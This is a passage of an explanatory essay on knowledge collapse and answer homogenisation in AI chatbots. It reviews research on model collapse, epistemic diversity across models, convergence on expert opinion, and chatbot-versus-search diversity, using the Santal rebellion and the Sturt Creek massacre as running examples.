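Rewards for rare knowledge, on the other hand, are larger in Peterson's model than in real life. A historian who finds a neglected account can publish it, but a student with an essay due tomorrow earns nothing extra for including Thakur. With weaker rewards, a real community would correct itself less than the one in the model.

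The assumption about generations matters most, because there is no collapse without it. Peterson cites a precedent from early Christianity, when communities copied their canonical texts and neglected or banned others, so that authors such as Basilides are now known only through writers who denounced them. Libraries and digital copies make such a loss less likely for the Santal proclamations. Peterson would answer that a surviving document is useless if nobody thinks it worth fetching, and the definition of knowledge collapse includes a decline in what people believe is available or worth having. But that kind of neglect can be reversed, as Guha showed by returning to the rebels' statements. The assumption about generations fits oral testimony, such as that from Sturt Creek, much better.

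### Models trained on the output of models

Peterson suggests that the generations could also stand for AI systems that use each other's output, as when a chatbot summarises an AI-written article based on AI-edited Wikipedia pages. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, examines the extreme case, model collapse, in which a developer trains each new model on text from the previous one.

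Rare cases vanish first because a limited sample can miss them by chance. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions Thakur, and that each new model trains on 1,000 documents written by the last. Even if every model copied the proportions perfectly, the chance that the first batch contained no mention of Thakur would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. After five generations, the chance of having lost him would be about 73 per cent. An explanation found in one document in ten would face almost no risk. A lost account cannot come back, because later models train only on the output of earlier ones. Real models also make errors, and sampling settings that favour likely text would speed up the loss.

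The output becomes stranger in later stages. Peterson reproduces an example from Shumailov and colleagues, who gave a small model a passage about medieval church towers. By the ninth generation, the model continued the passage with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

These experiments replaced most or all human text with model output, but developers can keep the old text and add to it, which later research found reduces the damage. In the Thakur example, the original human documents would stay in the collection, so the account could not disappear from it, although its share would shrink as text omitting him accumulated. Chatbots have also kept improving since 2024 even as machine-written text has spread across the web, so wholesale degeneration looks unlikely. A gradual decline in the share of rare material is more plausible and would be harder to detect.

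Keeping human text is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that a writer may take the substance of an article from ChatGPT but write every sentence themselves. AI-text detectors would not flag the article, even though it would repeat the model's answer. Journalists writing for the anniversary of the Santal rebellion could spread the standard account in this way. The paper acknowledges that writers who all relied on Google's top results could do the same, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

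### One model or many

Uniform answers from one source would matter little if people used many different sources. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that the danger comes from a few models becoming a central channel for knowledge, which gives the institutions behind them power over what the public notices. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a larger number of different models would slow that collapse.

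The researchers divided a fixed body of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training, each model generated new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, then divided it among the models as training data for the next round, and repeated the process for ten rounds. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts genuine text, so lower scores are better.

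The single model did best at first because it had all the data. It led for three rounds with OPT models and two with GPT-2 models, then deteriorated quickly. Groups of four had the best average over all ten rounds, though with a larger OPT model the best group size rose to 16. Replacing 10 per cent of the generated text with original Wikipedia text in each round helped, especially for the single model, but larger groups still came to perform better over time. Hodel and West suggest that models trained on different material can correct one another, because text that gives the model that wrote it no new information may still be informative to another.

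The result gives reason to worry about depending on one model, but it is only weak evidence about minority histories. The main experiments used models with about 125 million parameters, and the larger ones had about 350 million, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial chatbot. Perplexity averages over a whole text, so a group of models could score well while losing most of the rare accounts in it. The models also differed only in which random slice of Wikipedia they were trained on, whereas a test of minority histories might train one model on Santal sources and another on the Company's records. Commercial models may share far more training material, in which case several companies could offer the public little more variety than one.

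Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, has worked on a mathematical version of the same problem. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, begin with people who each receive an imperfect clue about some unknown quantity. They repeatedly revise their beliefs by averaging those of the people they listen to. An AI system also averages everyone's beliefs, giving some people more weight than others, and feeds the result back to them. Its output, a, changes according to

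a(next) = ρ × a(now) + (1 − ρ) × m(now)

where m is the weighted average of current beliefs and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old output the system keeps. A low ρ means fast retraining.

The paper then divides people into a majority and a minority who mostly listen to their own group. The majority's beliefs already carry too much weight, and fast retraining feeds them back before anyone can add independent information. When retraining is fast enough, no choice of weights reliably improves on having no AI across the range of societies considered. Giving the minority extra weight can help when the groups are moderately separate, but when they hardly listen to each other, the feedback also magnifies this correction, which can then overshoot. Several local systems, each trained on people who know a particular topic, improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes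 it worse on at least one topic.

This is a better argument for a Santal or Aboriginal archive with its own search tool than for a fixed quota in a general chatbot. The benchmark suits history poorly, however, because everyone's clue in the model is equally good, which makes a plain average the ideal answer. At Sturt Creek two people escaped and everybody else knew nothing, so an average over the population would give almost no weight to the only good evidence. The society in the model also reaches consensus with or without AI, so the model can show whose information shapes the consensus but not whether a second account survives beside it.

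### Accurate advice and less learning

In the theories so far, the harm comes from a narrow or skewed source. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a gloomier result for an AI that gives accurate advice. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. The effort of learning produces both. The learner benefits mainly from the specific knowledge, while the general knowledge adds a little to a stock the whole community shares. When AI supplies the specific knowledge, people learn less and add less to the shared stock.

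The stock, X, measures how precise the community's general knowledge is. It changes according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

where e is each person's effort, I is the size of the community that pools its knowledge, λ is the amount of shared knowledge that effort yields, and Σ² is the rate at which old knowledge goes out of date. If Σ² is 0.1 and people stop learning altogether, a stock of 10 falls to 5 after one period, 3.3 after two and 2.5 after three. As general knowledge shrinks, learning about specific cases becomes less useful, so people make even less effort. If effort responds strongly enough to incentives and the AI is accurate enough, the stock eventually falls to nothing.

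Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, observe that the model's outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which Acemoglu and his co-authors did not estimate. People might also put the time they save into other learning that adds to the common stock. The evidence is suggestive at best. On Stack Overflow, where programmers publicly answer one another's questions, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release, but Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved into private chats. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also cite a study of Wikipedia, which is closer to how the public learns history. It found that people read and wrote articles less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

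Written history should resist this process better than medicine or finance. The 1855 proclamations do not go out of date the way a treatment or an investment strategy does, so Σ² is low. Σ² is high for oral history, which can die with one person. The same effort per person also adds less to the stock of knowledge in a small community, so a small community is easier to push into decline. This gives some theoretical support to the claim that minority histories lose most. But X is a single quantity, so it can represent how much a community knows about its past but not how many versions of that past it keeps.

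Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model sorts people into identical cohorts that never overlap. The essay argues that evolutionary anthropology described the missing grandmother thirty years ago, and that including her would change the results about stability. The objection fits Sturt Creek, where older people kept alive an account that no public institution held. But the account's survival also depended on younger relatives learning it from them. If those relatives asked a chatbot instead, the overlap between generations would do less to preserve it.

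### The case for convergence on expert opinion

All these theories treat a move towards the centre as a loss. In the March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, the philosopher Dan Williams considers what the move might replace. He argues that social media shifted power from experts and established gatekeepers to the beliefs, biases and preferred styles of the wider public. Language models, which he calls a technocratising force, "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

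They may also do the job better than human experts. In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann wanted bureaus of specialists to inform public debate. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that summarises the essay, a chatbot can apply specialist knowledge to one person's particular question and keep answering however sceptical that person is, without seeming condescending. John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, supports the argument with data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes the article's comparison with radio and television, which carried mostly the voices of elites and experts because few people could afford to broadcast. The survey concerns politics, so it can support the general claim about influence but provides little evidence about the past.

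The argument is strong when applied to history, where the variety lost to convergence may be mostly mistakes. Someone who has seen Holocaust denial on social media can ask a chatbot about every supposed anomaly at Auschwitz and get the documentary evidence at any hour. If chatbots can change readers' minds, as some experiments suggest, that is a substantial public good. Convergence on expert opinion can even favour minority histories, because specialists have often recovered what popular memory leaves out. A reader who knew only a schoolbook paragraph on the Santals would learn more from an answer based on Guha and Chakrabarty, even if every other user got the same answer.

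Williams writes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that the convergence of models "might reduce epistemic diversity in broader society". Hvylya reports that Williams finds the same weakness in Lippmann's plan, which relied on experts to serve the public and gave too little weight to democratic disagreement.

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) tested whether models follow expert opinion in economics. They gave 15 models 885 propositions that panels of leading economists had judged between 2011 and January 2026. Each model chose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash picked the economists' most common answer 64.6 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 63.6 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.1 45.2 per cent. Many misses were small, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of the most common answer on 96.6 per cent of propositions.

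The models did worse on propositions from after 2019. About 74 per cent of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul took account of how divided and uncertain the economists were, which suggests that the main difficulty was disagreement rather than novelty. Part of the effect of disagreement is built into the measure. If 40 per cent of a panel agrees with a proposition and the rest is split among other answers, an economist picked at random would match the most common answer only 40 per cent of the time.

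The models expressed less doubt than the economists. They chose "uncertain" in 12.5 per cent of cases, against about 26 per cent for the economists who gave an opinion, and rated their confidence at 7.5 out of 10 on average, against the economists' 5.8. A user would therefore think economists were surer than they are. The study used one prompt, a temperature of zero and mostly no extended reasoning, so a chatbot in ordinary use might express more doubt.

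### Where the experts' record has gaps

Expert agreement deserves the most trust where experts can gather new evidence. A researcher who doubts that a vaccine works can run another trial, and economists collect new data every month. Historians can sometimes find a new document or excavate a site, but they cannot repeat an event that nobody recorded.

This hardly affects the case against denial, since historians' agreement about Auschwitz is as well founded as doctors' agreement on vaccines. The argument is weaker for the causes of the Santal rebellion, because popular retellings of a rebellion can easily outnumber the specialist studies in a model's training data. Economists publish a great deal on the questions their panels answer, so the most frequent view will often match the expert view. In history the two may not match, and even when they do, the experts can be wrong, as when many scholars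 repeated Hunter's story of a peaceful march to Calcutta.

Sturt Creek is a harder case. A model that followed the published expert record perfectly in 2008, the year before the archaeologists' visit, would have had almost nothing to report. The descendants knew about the massacre, but no panel of academic historians would have included them. A survey of economists at least records their disagreements, but historians may have nothing to disagree about when a massacre has left no documents, and a model can fail to distinguish their silence from a settled question.

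## Sampling experiments on how often models give the same few answers

Theories of knowledge collapse assume that chatbots give a narrow range of answers. To measure how narrow it is, researchers ask a model the same open question many times, usually in a new conversation each time, and count the different valid answers. They repeat this with other models to see whether a second chatbot would add new answers. Users don't see one another's conversations, so a hundred runs give a rough idea of what a hundred people would read if they asked the same question.

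The count means little without knowing how many answers were possible. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, compare the set of answers a model gives, A′, with a reference set of valid ones, A:

coverage = |A ∩ A′| / |A|

The numerator is the number of answers in both sets. If historians had documented five explanations of the Santal rebellion and a chatbot's answers mentioned only three of them (debt, rents and corrupt officials), its coverage would be three-fifths. Rewording an answer or inventing one does not add to the count. Kirsten and colleagues call a model narrow when it covers fewer valid answers than some threshold, but they set no general threshold because the right level depends on the question and the user.

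### Physicists, composers and proofs

Kirsten and colleagues tested ten models, from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash down to open models with three or four billion parameters. In the first task, they asked for a well-known member of each of six professions in six forms: a name, an article, a biography, a poem, a quotation and a story. Each model answered each of the 36 prompts 100 times. GPT-4o then identified the main person in each answer and judged whether anyone missing from Wikipedia's lists was real and well known. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the automatic labels from the whole study and agreed with all of them.

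| Profession | People on Wikipedia's list | People the ten models named | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman philosopher | 316 | 77 | 24% |
| Chemist | 670 | 153 | 23% |
| Computer scientist | 708 | 125 | 18% |
| Physicist | 1,077 | 70 | 6% |
| Poet | 2,499 | 147 | 6% |
| Composer | 4,983 | 121 | 2% |

Each row draws on about 6,000 answers. The percentages depend heavily on the length of Wikipedia's list. The models named almost as many composers as computer scientists, but Wikipedia lists seven times as many composers. Even so, the models named only 70 different physicists in about 6,000 answers, and none named the film composers John Williams or Hans Zimmer.

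Ten answers from a single model contained far fewer names, with averages ranging from 1.9 different valid names for Gemini 3 Flash to 4 for the small Qwen 2.5. All 100 articles that Llama 4 Scout wrote about a well-known physicist were about Stephen Hawking.

In four of the five model families, the newer model gave fewer names than the older one. Google's average fell from 3.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.9 with Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI's fell slightly, from 2.5 with GPT-4o to 2.2 with GPT-5.2. Some of these pairs also differ in size, so age may not be the cause. Kirsten and colleagues cite another study that counted factual claims and found newer models more varied.

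The second task used nine mathematical problems with several known proofs, and each model made ten attempts at each. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, models kept returning Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200. The other proofs are just as valid, whereas on a historical question models might converge on an answer because the evidence favours it. Euclid's proof is short and easy to teach, though, which may be a good reason to offer it first. The most common proof sometimes differed between models. For Fermat's little theorem, another result about primes, the Gemini models used induction while the GPT models usually used a theorem of Euler's, so someone who consulted both companies' chatbots could learn two proofs.

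Models may still name the same few people when they are given documents to work from. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), models that answered from sources named only 26 of the 939 people on a roster, and ten of those 26 received 79.7 per cent of the mentions. There were only 128 mentions in total, so most of the roster would have gone unnamed even if no one had been mentioned twice.

### What persistent asking recovers

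All these figures for famous people and proofs describe accessible diversity. To estimate latent diversity, Kirsten and colleagues started a new conversation in each round and told the model to avoid everyone it had already named. They also tried two approaches closer to normal use. In one, the user asked "Can you suggest a different person?" nine times in the same conversation. In the other, the user asked for ten responses at once.

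Across the models and prompts, ten ordinary answers contained an average of 2.9 different valid names. Excluding earlier names raised this to 7.8, and follow-up requests raised it to 8.2. Asking for ten responses at once also raised the number for every model, but by less than the other two methods. The most frequent person's share of the answers fell from about 11.5 per cent to 3 or 4 per cent. The answers were still skewed towards famous people, and some parts of the Wikipedia lists never appeared.

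When the ten models' answers are pooled, follow-up requests produced 511 different people, but exclusion produced only 275, not many more than the 227 from ordinary prompting. Kirsten and colleagues explain that exclusion leads different models through the same sequence of less famous names. Using exclusion with a second chatbot would therefore add less than the figures for a single model suggest.

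They summarise the gap for one question as a ratio:

accessible–latent ratio = valid names from ordinary prompting / valid names from exclusion

When asked to name a well-known physicist, Gemini 3 Flash gave 97 valid names in 100 rounds of exclusion. Its ratio was 0.01, meaning 100 ordinary answers contained only one distinct name. With exclusion, it named more physicists than all ten models combined had in 6,000 ordinary answers, although its 97 may include people outside Wikipedia's list.

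The size of the gap helps show why a model's answers are narrow. Gemini clearly had the other physicists' names in its parametric memory, so its answers were narrow because training and prompting steer it to one of them. Calderon and colleagues' work on stored and recalled facts suggested the same. In such cases, developers could change the tuning, the hidden instructions or the interface. If exclusion also yields few valid names, the model may not have any more stored, or may be unable to recall them, and it probably needs documents or further training. The same test could show whether a chatbot that omits Thakur has the leaders' explanation in memory.

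On its own, the ratio can mislead, because a model with little to recover may score well. Qwen 2.5 often had a higher ratio than the stronger models, but 71 per cent of the names it produced under exclusion were invalid. It once presented a quotation from Aristotle as the words of a woman philosopher.

Changing the temperature made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash named about as many people at 1.5 as at 0.5. Its sample chemist stories at 1.0 and 1.5 differed in style, but both were about Antoine Lavoisier.

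### Great figures in ten languages

In *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue (2024) tested whether the language of a question changes which historical figures models list as great. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B for the greatest, most famous, most important, most influential or most impactful person in each of 15 roles, such as chemist, poet and military leader. They asked each question five times in each of ten languages, which gave 11,250 answers. The answers contained 5.8 names on average, and the researchers counted every name.

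Alan Turing appeared in 96.4 per cent of the answers about computer scientists, and Adam Smith in 96.3 per cent of those about economists. In every role, at least one person appeared in more than two-thirds of the answers. Among military leaders, Alexander the Great appeared in 84.8 per cent and Saladin in 13.1 per cent. Goethals and Rhue calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same number of mentions and close to 1 when one person gets nearly all of them. The coefficient was above 0.70 for every role.

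The most frequent name in each category was mostly the same across languages. Isaac Newton was the most frequent mathematician in all ten, and Shakespeare the most frequent writer. Gandhi was the most frequent political figure in six, Mao Zedong in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali.

Names further down the lists varied more. Questions in Urdu produced 918 different names, compared with 468 in French, and the models named 384 poets but only 85 economists. Languages with more similar vocabularies tended to produce more similar lists. The extra names in Urdu may include local figures whom a French speaker would not hear about. But Goethals and Rhue did not report checking whether each name suited the question, so some of the variety may come from errors.

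Words like "greatest" and "most famous" encourage consensus answers, and people might well give similar ones. Goethals and Rhue had no human answers for comparison, and they suggest surveying speakers of each language.

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven newer models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 21 inventions and discoveries with documented rival claimants, in twelve languages. Of 75,896 answers, 60.5 per cent presented the credit as open. Another 34.9 per cent gave a main claimant but also named a rival or acknowledged a dispute, and only 4.6 per cent named one person as a settled fact. Some questions named two claimants ("Who invented X, A or B?"), which makes it harder to overlook one, so the 4.6 per cent figure may be too low for users who simply ask who invented something.

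The language of the question mattered most for the less dominant claimants. Alexander Popov, whom Russia honours as the inventor of radio, appeared in 85 per cent of answers in Russian and about half of those in other languages. Dominant figures such as Guglielmo Marconi and Alexander Graham Bell appeared in 98 to 100 per cent of answers in every language. Someone who asks in English may therefore read about Marconi but not Popov.

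Asking in a claimant's own language gave a larger advantage when the claimant's country had done more to commemorate the person, for example with a holiday, a banknote or a statue. This is bad news for minority histories that no state commemorates, though none of the twelve languages was a minority language like Santali.

### Similarity scores and the "Artificial Hivemind"

Many open questions have no list of valid answers, so Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar the models' answers were to each other. They used a program that turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, treated as vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts.

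The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to chatbots, and chose 100 of them for the main test. They examined more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and took 50 answers per question from each. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

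Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers could be told apart. For each question, they selected the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models and counted how many models had written them. If each model had its own way of answering, all 50 should come from one model. On average, they came from about eight. According to the University of Washington's *Allen School researchers earn NeurIPS Best Paper Award for Artificial Hivemind effect* (2026), the study won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

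Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores overstate how similar the answers are. Two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a length and tone, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. When the researchers compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

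The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If the answers had been completely mixed, the top 50 would have come from about 22 models, so eight is between full separation and full mixing, but closer to separation.

Neither study compared the models' answers with people's. The river is one of the oldest images for time, and people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting a small set of human answers but did not use it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

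They still found strong concentration when they asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5 per cent used a river, compared with 90.2 per cent of the answers they obtained from Jiang and colleagues. The rest used rarer images, and many of these came from models that gave several metaphors instead of one. The answers from each of the 15 models had an average similarity of about 0.8, so the effect persisted in these newer models.

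Schaeffer and colleagues also found that answers can score as less similar without containing many new ideas. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, the answers became considerably less similar on the embedding measures. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that change could have been due to chance. For historical questions, counting distinct claims or names is therefore safer than relying on a similarity score.

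### When one answer is enough

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide requests into eight types and define useful variety separately for each. A simple factual question should get the same answer every time, while a request for one of several correct answers can get different ones, and riddles can differ in their creative elements. They place questions about societies and history under "Encyclopedia Inquiry", where useful variety means different factual perspectives backed by credible sources.

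To test the distinction, they asked models for five responses to each prompt. When the instructions asked only for different responses, models gave an average of about two different answers to questions with only one correct answer, so at least one of the two had to be wrong. When the instructions explained that the answer should stay the same, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently gave one answer. Jain and colleagues warn that a crude attempt to add variety could misrepresent historical events.

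Twenty-two people judged whether pairs of answers differed in a way that mattered. Language models given the definition for each type of request matched these judgements better than embedding similarity did (a correlation of 0.93 against 0.81). The advantage was less clear on encyclopedia questions, which made up only 15 of the pairs.

The wording of a historical question does not always show what type of question it is. "Why did the Santals rebel?" is an encyclopedia question and should bring out several perspectives. "When did the Santal rebellion begin?" seems to have one answer, but historians give dates in both June and July. A model that classified this question by its wording would learn to repeat 30 June more reliably and leave out the minority accounts. Someone has to know about the dispute before the system can treat the question as open.

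Many of the questions people ask chatbots have more than one valid answer. Kirsten and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 500 short questions from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and it placed about 75 per cent in this category. The sample was not limited to history, so the share among historical questions may differ.

### From famous names to a people's past

Chatbots' frequent naming of Einstein does little harm to the record of other physicists, who are far better documented than the Sturt Creek killings. Coverage scores also count every missing name equally. If a list included 50 African chemists, a model that missed all of them would score the same as one that missed 50 chemists at random.

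Women philosophers had the highest coverage in the professions task, but that is not evidence that models treat women's history well. The prompt asked for women, and Wikipedia's list of women philosophers was the shortest of the six. A prompt that asked only for philosophers would have tested whether women appeared unprompted. Kirsten and colleagues treat the representation of groups and the coverage of their knowledge as separate concerns, since a model can mention every group and still convey only a little of what each group knows.

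Kirsten and colleagues acknowledge that their reference lists from Wikipedia are incomplete and may carry existing biases. They argue that true coverage must be lower than measured coverage, because the lists leave out valid people. For history, omissions from such lists matter more than the coverage percentage. If the list of valid explanations for the Santal rebellion contained only debt, rents and corrupt officials, a chatbot that never mentioned Thakur could score 100 per cent.

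Counting variety between answers can also give a higher score to a less informative chatbot. Suppose one chatbot always explains debt, rents and what the leaders said about Thakur, while another picks one of the three at random. The second would look more varied in a test that recorded only the main explanation in each answer, as the professions task did with the main person. But its users would learn less, because each would read only one explanation.

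## Comparisons with web search

The experiments on physicists, proofs and metaphors did not compare chatbots with search engines, so they do not show whether chatbots are narrower than the tools they replace.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, revised 2026), Wright, Masud and colleagues compared 27 language models with the top 40 pages from Google on each of 155 topics. They counted the separate claims that each source made, rather than counting names or measuring similarity.

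### Splitting answers into claims

Thirty of the topics were general, such as slavery and democracy. The other 125 were mostly public figures and historical events from 12 countries. They included the Soweto uprising in South Africa, the Jallianwala Bagh massacre and the Indian Rebellion of 1857, which began two years after the Santals rose. The researchers put each topic into 200 prompt templates like the requests real users write, such as a request for an essay. They left out templates for fiction, outlines and lists of references.

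The models, released between November 2022 and August 2025, came from four families: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT. Each model answered every request once from parametric memory and once with RAG, using passages from the top 20 Google results for the topic. This produced about 1.7 million responses.

Llama 3.1 70B split the responses into about 70 million individual claims. Another program then grouped claims with the same meaning, putting two together only if each implied the other. "Debt drove the Santals to revolt" and "The Santals rebelled because of debt" would count as one claim. "The Santals rebelled" would stay separate, because it implies nothing about debt.

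The rule is stricter than the embedding scores used in "Artificial Hivemind". Wright and colleagues report an embedding similarity of 0.94 between a sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and a sentence denying it.

An automated judge, which the researchers had checked against human ratings, gave the groups of claims 4.17 out of 5 for coherence, but found that about 14 per cent of the ungrouped claims it examined belonged in an existing group. Each missed match makes a source look more varied than it is. If the program missed more matches among web pages, whose many writers word things differently, the score for search would be too high.

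### Hill-Shannon diversity

Wright and colleagues scored each set of claims with a measure that ecologists use for species, Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, and the sum runs over all groups. Four equally common claims score 4. If one claim makes up 85 per cent of the total and three others make up 5 per cent each, the score is about 1.8.

The score can be read as an effective number of equally common claims, so a source that scores twice as high as another is, in this sense, twice as diverse. If a model attributed the Santal rebellion to debt 85 per cent of the time, and to rents, corrupt officials and Thakur's command 5 per cent of the time each, its four causes would score slightly lower than two causes given equally often.

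The score also depends on how thoroughly researchers have sampled each source. An hour of birdwatching might reveal nearly every species in a small wood but miss many in a rainforest, so equal effort makes the two look more alike than they are. To correct for this, Wright and colleagues estimated the sample coverage, C:

C = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Here n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of groups that contain exactly one claim, and f₂ is the number that contain exactly two. If 1,000 claims included 200 groups of one and 100 groups of two, C would be about 0.80, and roughly one in five further claims would be new. (This differs from the coverage in the experiments on famous names, which compared a model's answers with a list of valid ones.) For each topic, the researchers randomly removed claims from the better-sampled models until every model's sample coverage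 matched the lowest.

The 40 Google pages usually had much lower sample coverage than any model. The researchers did not cut the models' samples further to match, so their method probably understates how diverse search is.

### Search ahead of all 27 models

Google's pages scored 3,110 on average across the topics. The best model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, so search was 18.7 per cent more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), says that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7 per cent less varied information than Google, but GPT-5's score was 15.7 per cent lower than Google's.

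Most models were much further behind. In a statistical model fitted to all the results, the average score was about 940 for answers from memory and 1,596 for answers with RAG. Search scored more than three times as high as memory and nearly twice as high as RAG. The size of its lead is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 990 to 3,350 points for its advantage over memory.

Diversity rose with newer versions in every family except Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o. This counts against the idea that each generation of models is narrower than the last. In the experiments on famous names, newer models usually named fewer people, but both results can be true because those experiments recorded only the main person in each answer, while Wright and colleagues counted every claim. A newer model could choose Stephen Hawking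 every time and still say more varied things about him.

Smaller models produced more varied claims than larger ones. Medium-sized models scored about 910 for variety on average, small ones about 219 points more and large ones about 186 points less. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so concentrate on fewer continuations. OpenAI does not disclose the sizes of its models, so this pattern is based only on the open models.

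Invented claims may have raised the small models' diversity scores, because the method does not check whether claims are true. Smaller models tend to invent more, as Smith and colleagues found with scholarly references. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity has to be considered alongside factual accuracy. Errors on web pages could also raise the score for search.

The score also does not measure whether a particular minority account survives. If a source made 1,000 equally common claims and lost the one about Thakur, its score would fall from 1,000 to 999.

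### Retrieval and the English-language record

RAG added about 657 points on average, with larger gains for general topics and topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for those from the other countries. It helped more where the Google results for a country's topics were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general group. This suggests that retrieval widens a model's answers when the documents it finds are varied. Wright and colleagues ran the searches in Google's US region, however, which may have missed material about other countries.

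When the models answered from memory, differences between countries were mostly small, though topics from Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil scored somewhat higher than the rest. Since the score doesn't measure accuracy, the models may have known more about those countries or made more up.

In a separate test, the researchers examined whose version of events the models had learned. They took Wikipedia articles on topics from eight countries, in English and in a local language, split them into claims, and looked for those claims in what the models had written from memory. For five of the countries, the models' answers reflected a significantly wider range of claims from English Wikipedia than from the local-language one. The difference was not significant for the other three.

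All the requests were in English, so the results describe what an English-speaking user gets. Guey and colleagues' work on rival inventors suggests that asking in another language can change the answer. The test also covered only languages whose Wikipedias are among the 20 most active, which excludes Santali. If a people's history is mostly oral, there might be few claims about it in any Wikipedia for a model to match.

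### Forty pages and one reader

Hardly anyone reads 40 search results. In the study, that many pages came to about 513,000 tokens per topic, the length of several novels. The pages averaged 12,836 tokens, but the median was only 2,132 because a few very long documents raised the average. Much of the variety may therefore lie in long texts that few searchers would open.

The comparison also favors the models, because nobody asks a chatbot about the same topic in 200 ways. At up to 2,100 tokens each, the 200 answers could have totaled 420,000 tokens. The totals for the models and for web search both describe what a large group of people might find between them, which is how Wright and colleagues interpret their result.

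But people read some search results more than others. Suppose ten pages each gave a different explanation of the Santal rebellion. If equal numbers of people read each page, the explanations they read would score 10. If half read the first page and the rest divided evenly among the other nine, the score would fall to 6. If nine in ten read the first page, it would be about 1.7. These invented figures show how quickly concentrated reading could erase a lead of 18.7 per cent. Adjusting for how people use chatbots would lower the models' scores too, since many users probably ask in similar words.

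In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) compared Google's ordinary search results with five AI search systems: Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above its results), Gemini, Perplexity's Sonar and two versions of GPT-4o. They used 4,706 queries about politics, science, shopping, recent events and general matters. For ordinary search, they counted only the title, address and short extract of each of the top ten results, which is what someone would see without clicking.

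The researchers listed the main concepts that came up for each query and calculated what share of them each system mentioned. By this measure, search had little or no advantage. Ordinary search and Gemini each covered 78 per cent on average, and GPT-4o with an optional search tool covered 71 per cent. The first five results were usually enough to reach high coverage. When the researchers used the full text of the pages, search covered more concepts but also brought in material that was less relevant.

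The two studies are fairly consistent. Search offers more than an AI answer to people who open several pages, and about as much to people who only skim the results. Search also did better on ambiguous or badly worded queries. For the 10 per cent of queries on which the systems agreed least, ordinary search covered a median of 67 per cent of the concepts, against 55 per cent for AI Overviews.

Search results also leave disagreements visible. Kirsten and colleagues asked the systems questions that could have a positive, negative or mixed answer. All ten ordinary results took the same position for only 16 per cent of the questions. The AI systems had to combine their sources into one response, and 74 per cent of their responses took one side. On the date of the Santal rebellion, a page of results might show June in one extract and July in another, which would give the reader a chance to notice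 the dispute. An AI answer might give only 30 June.

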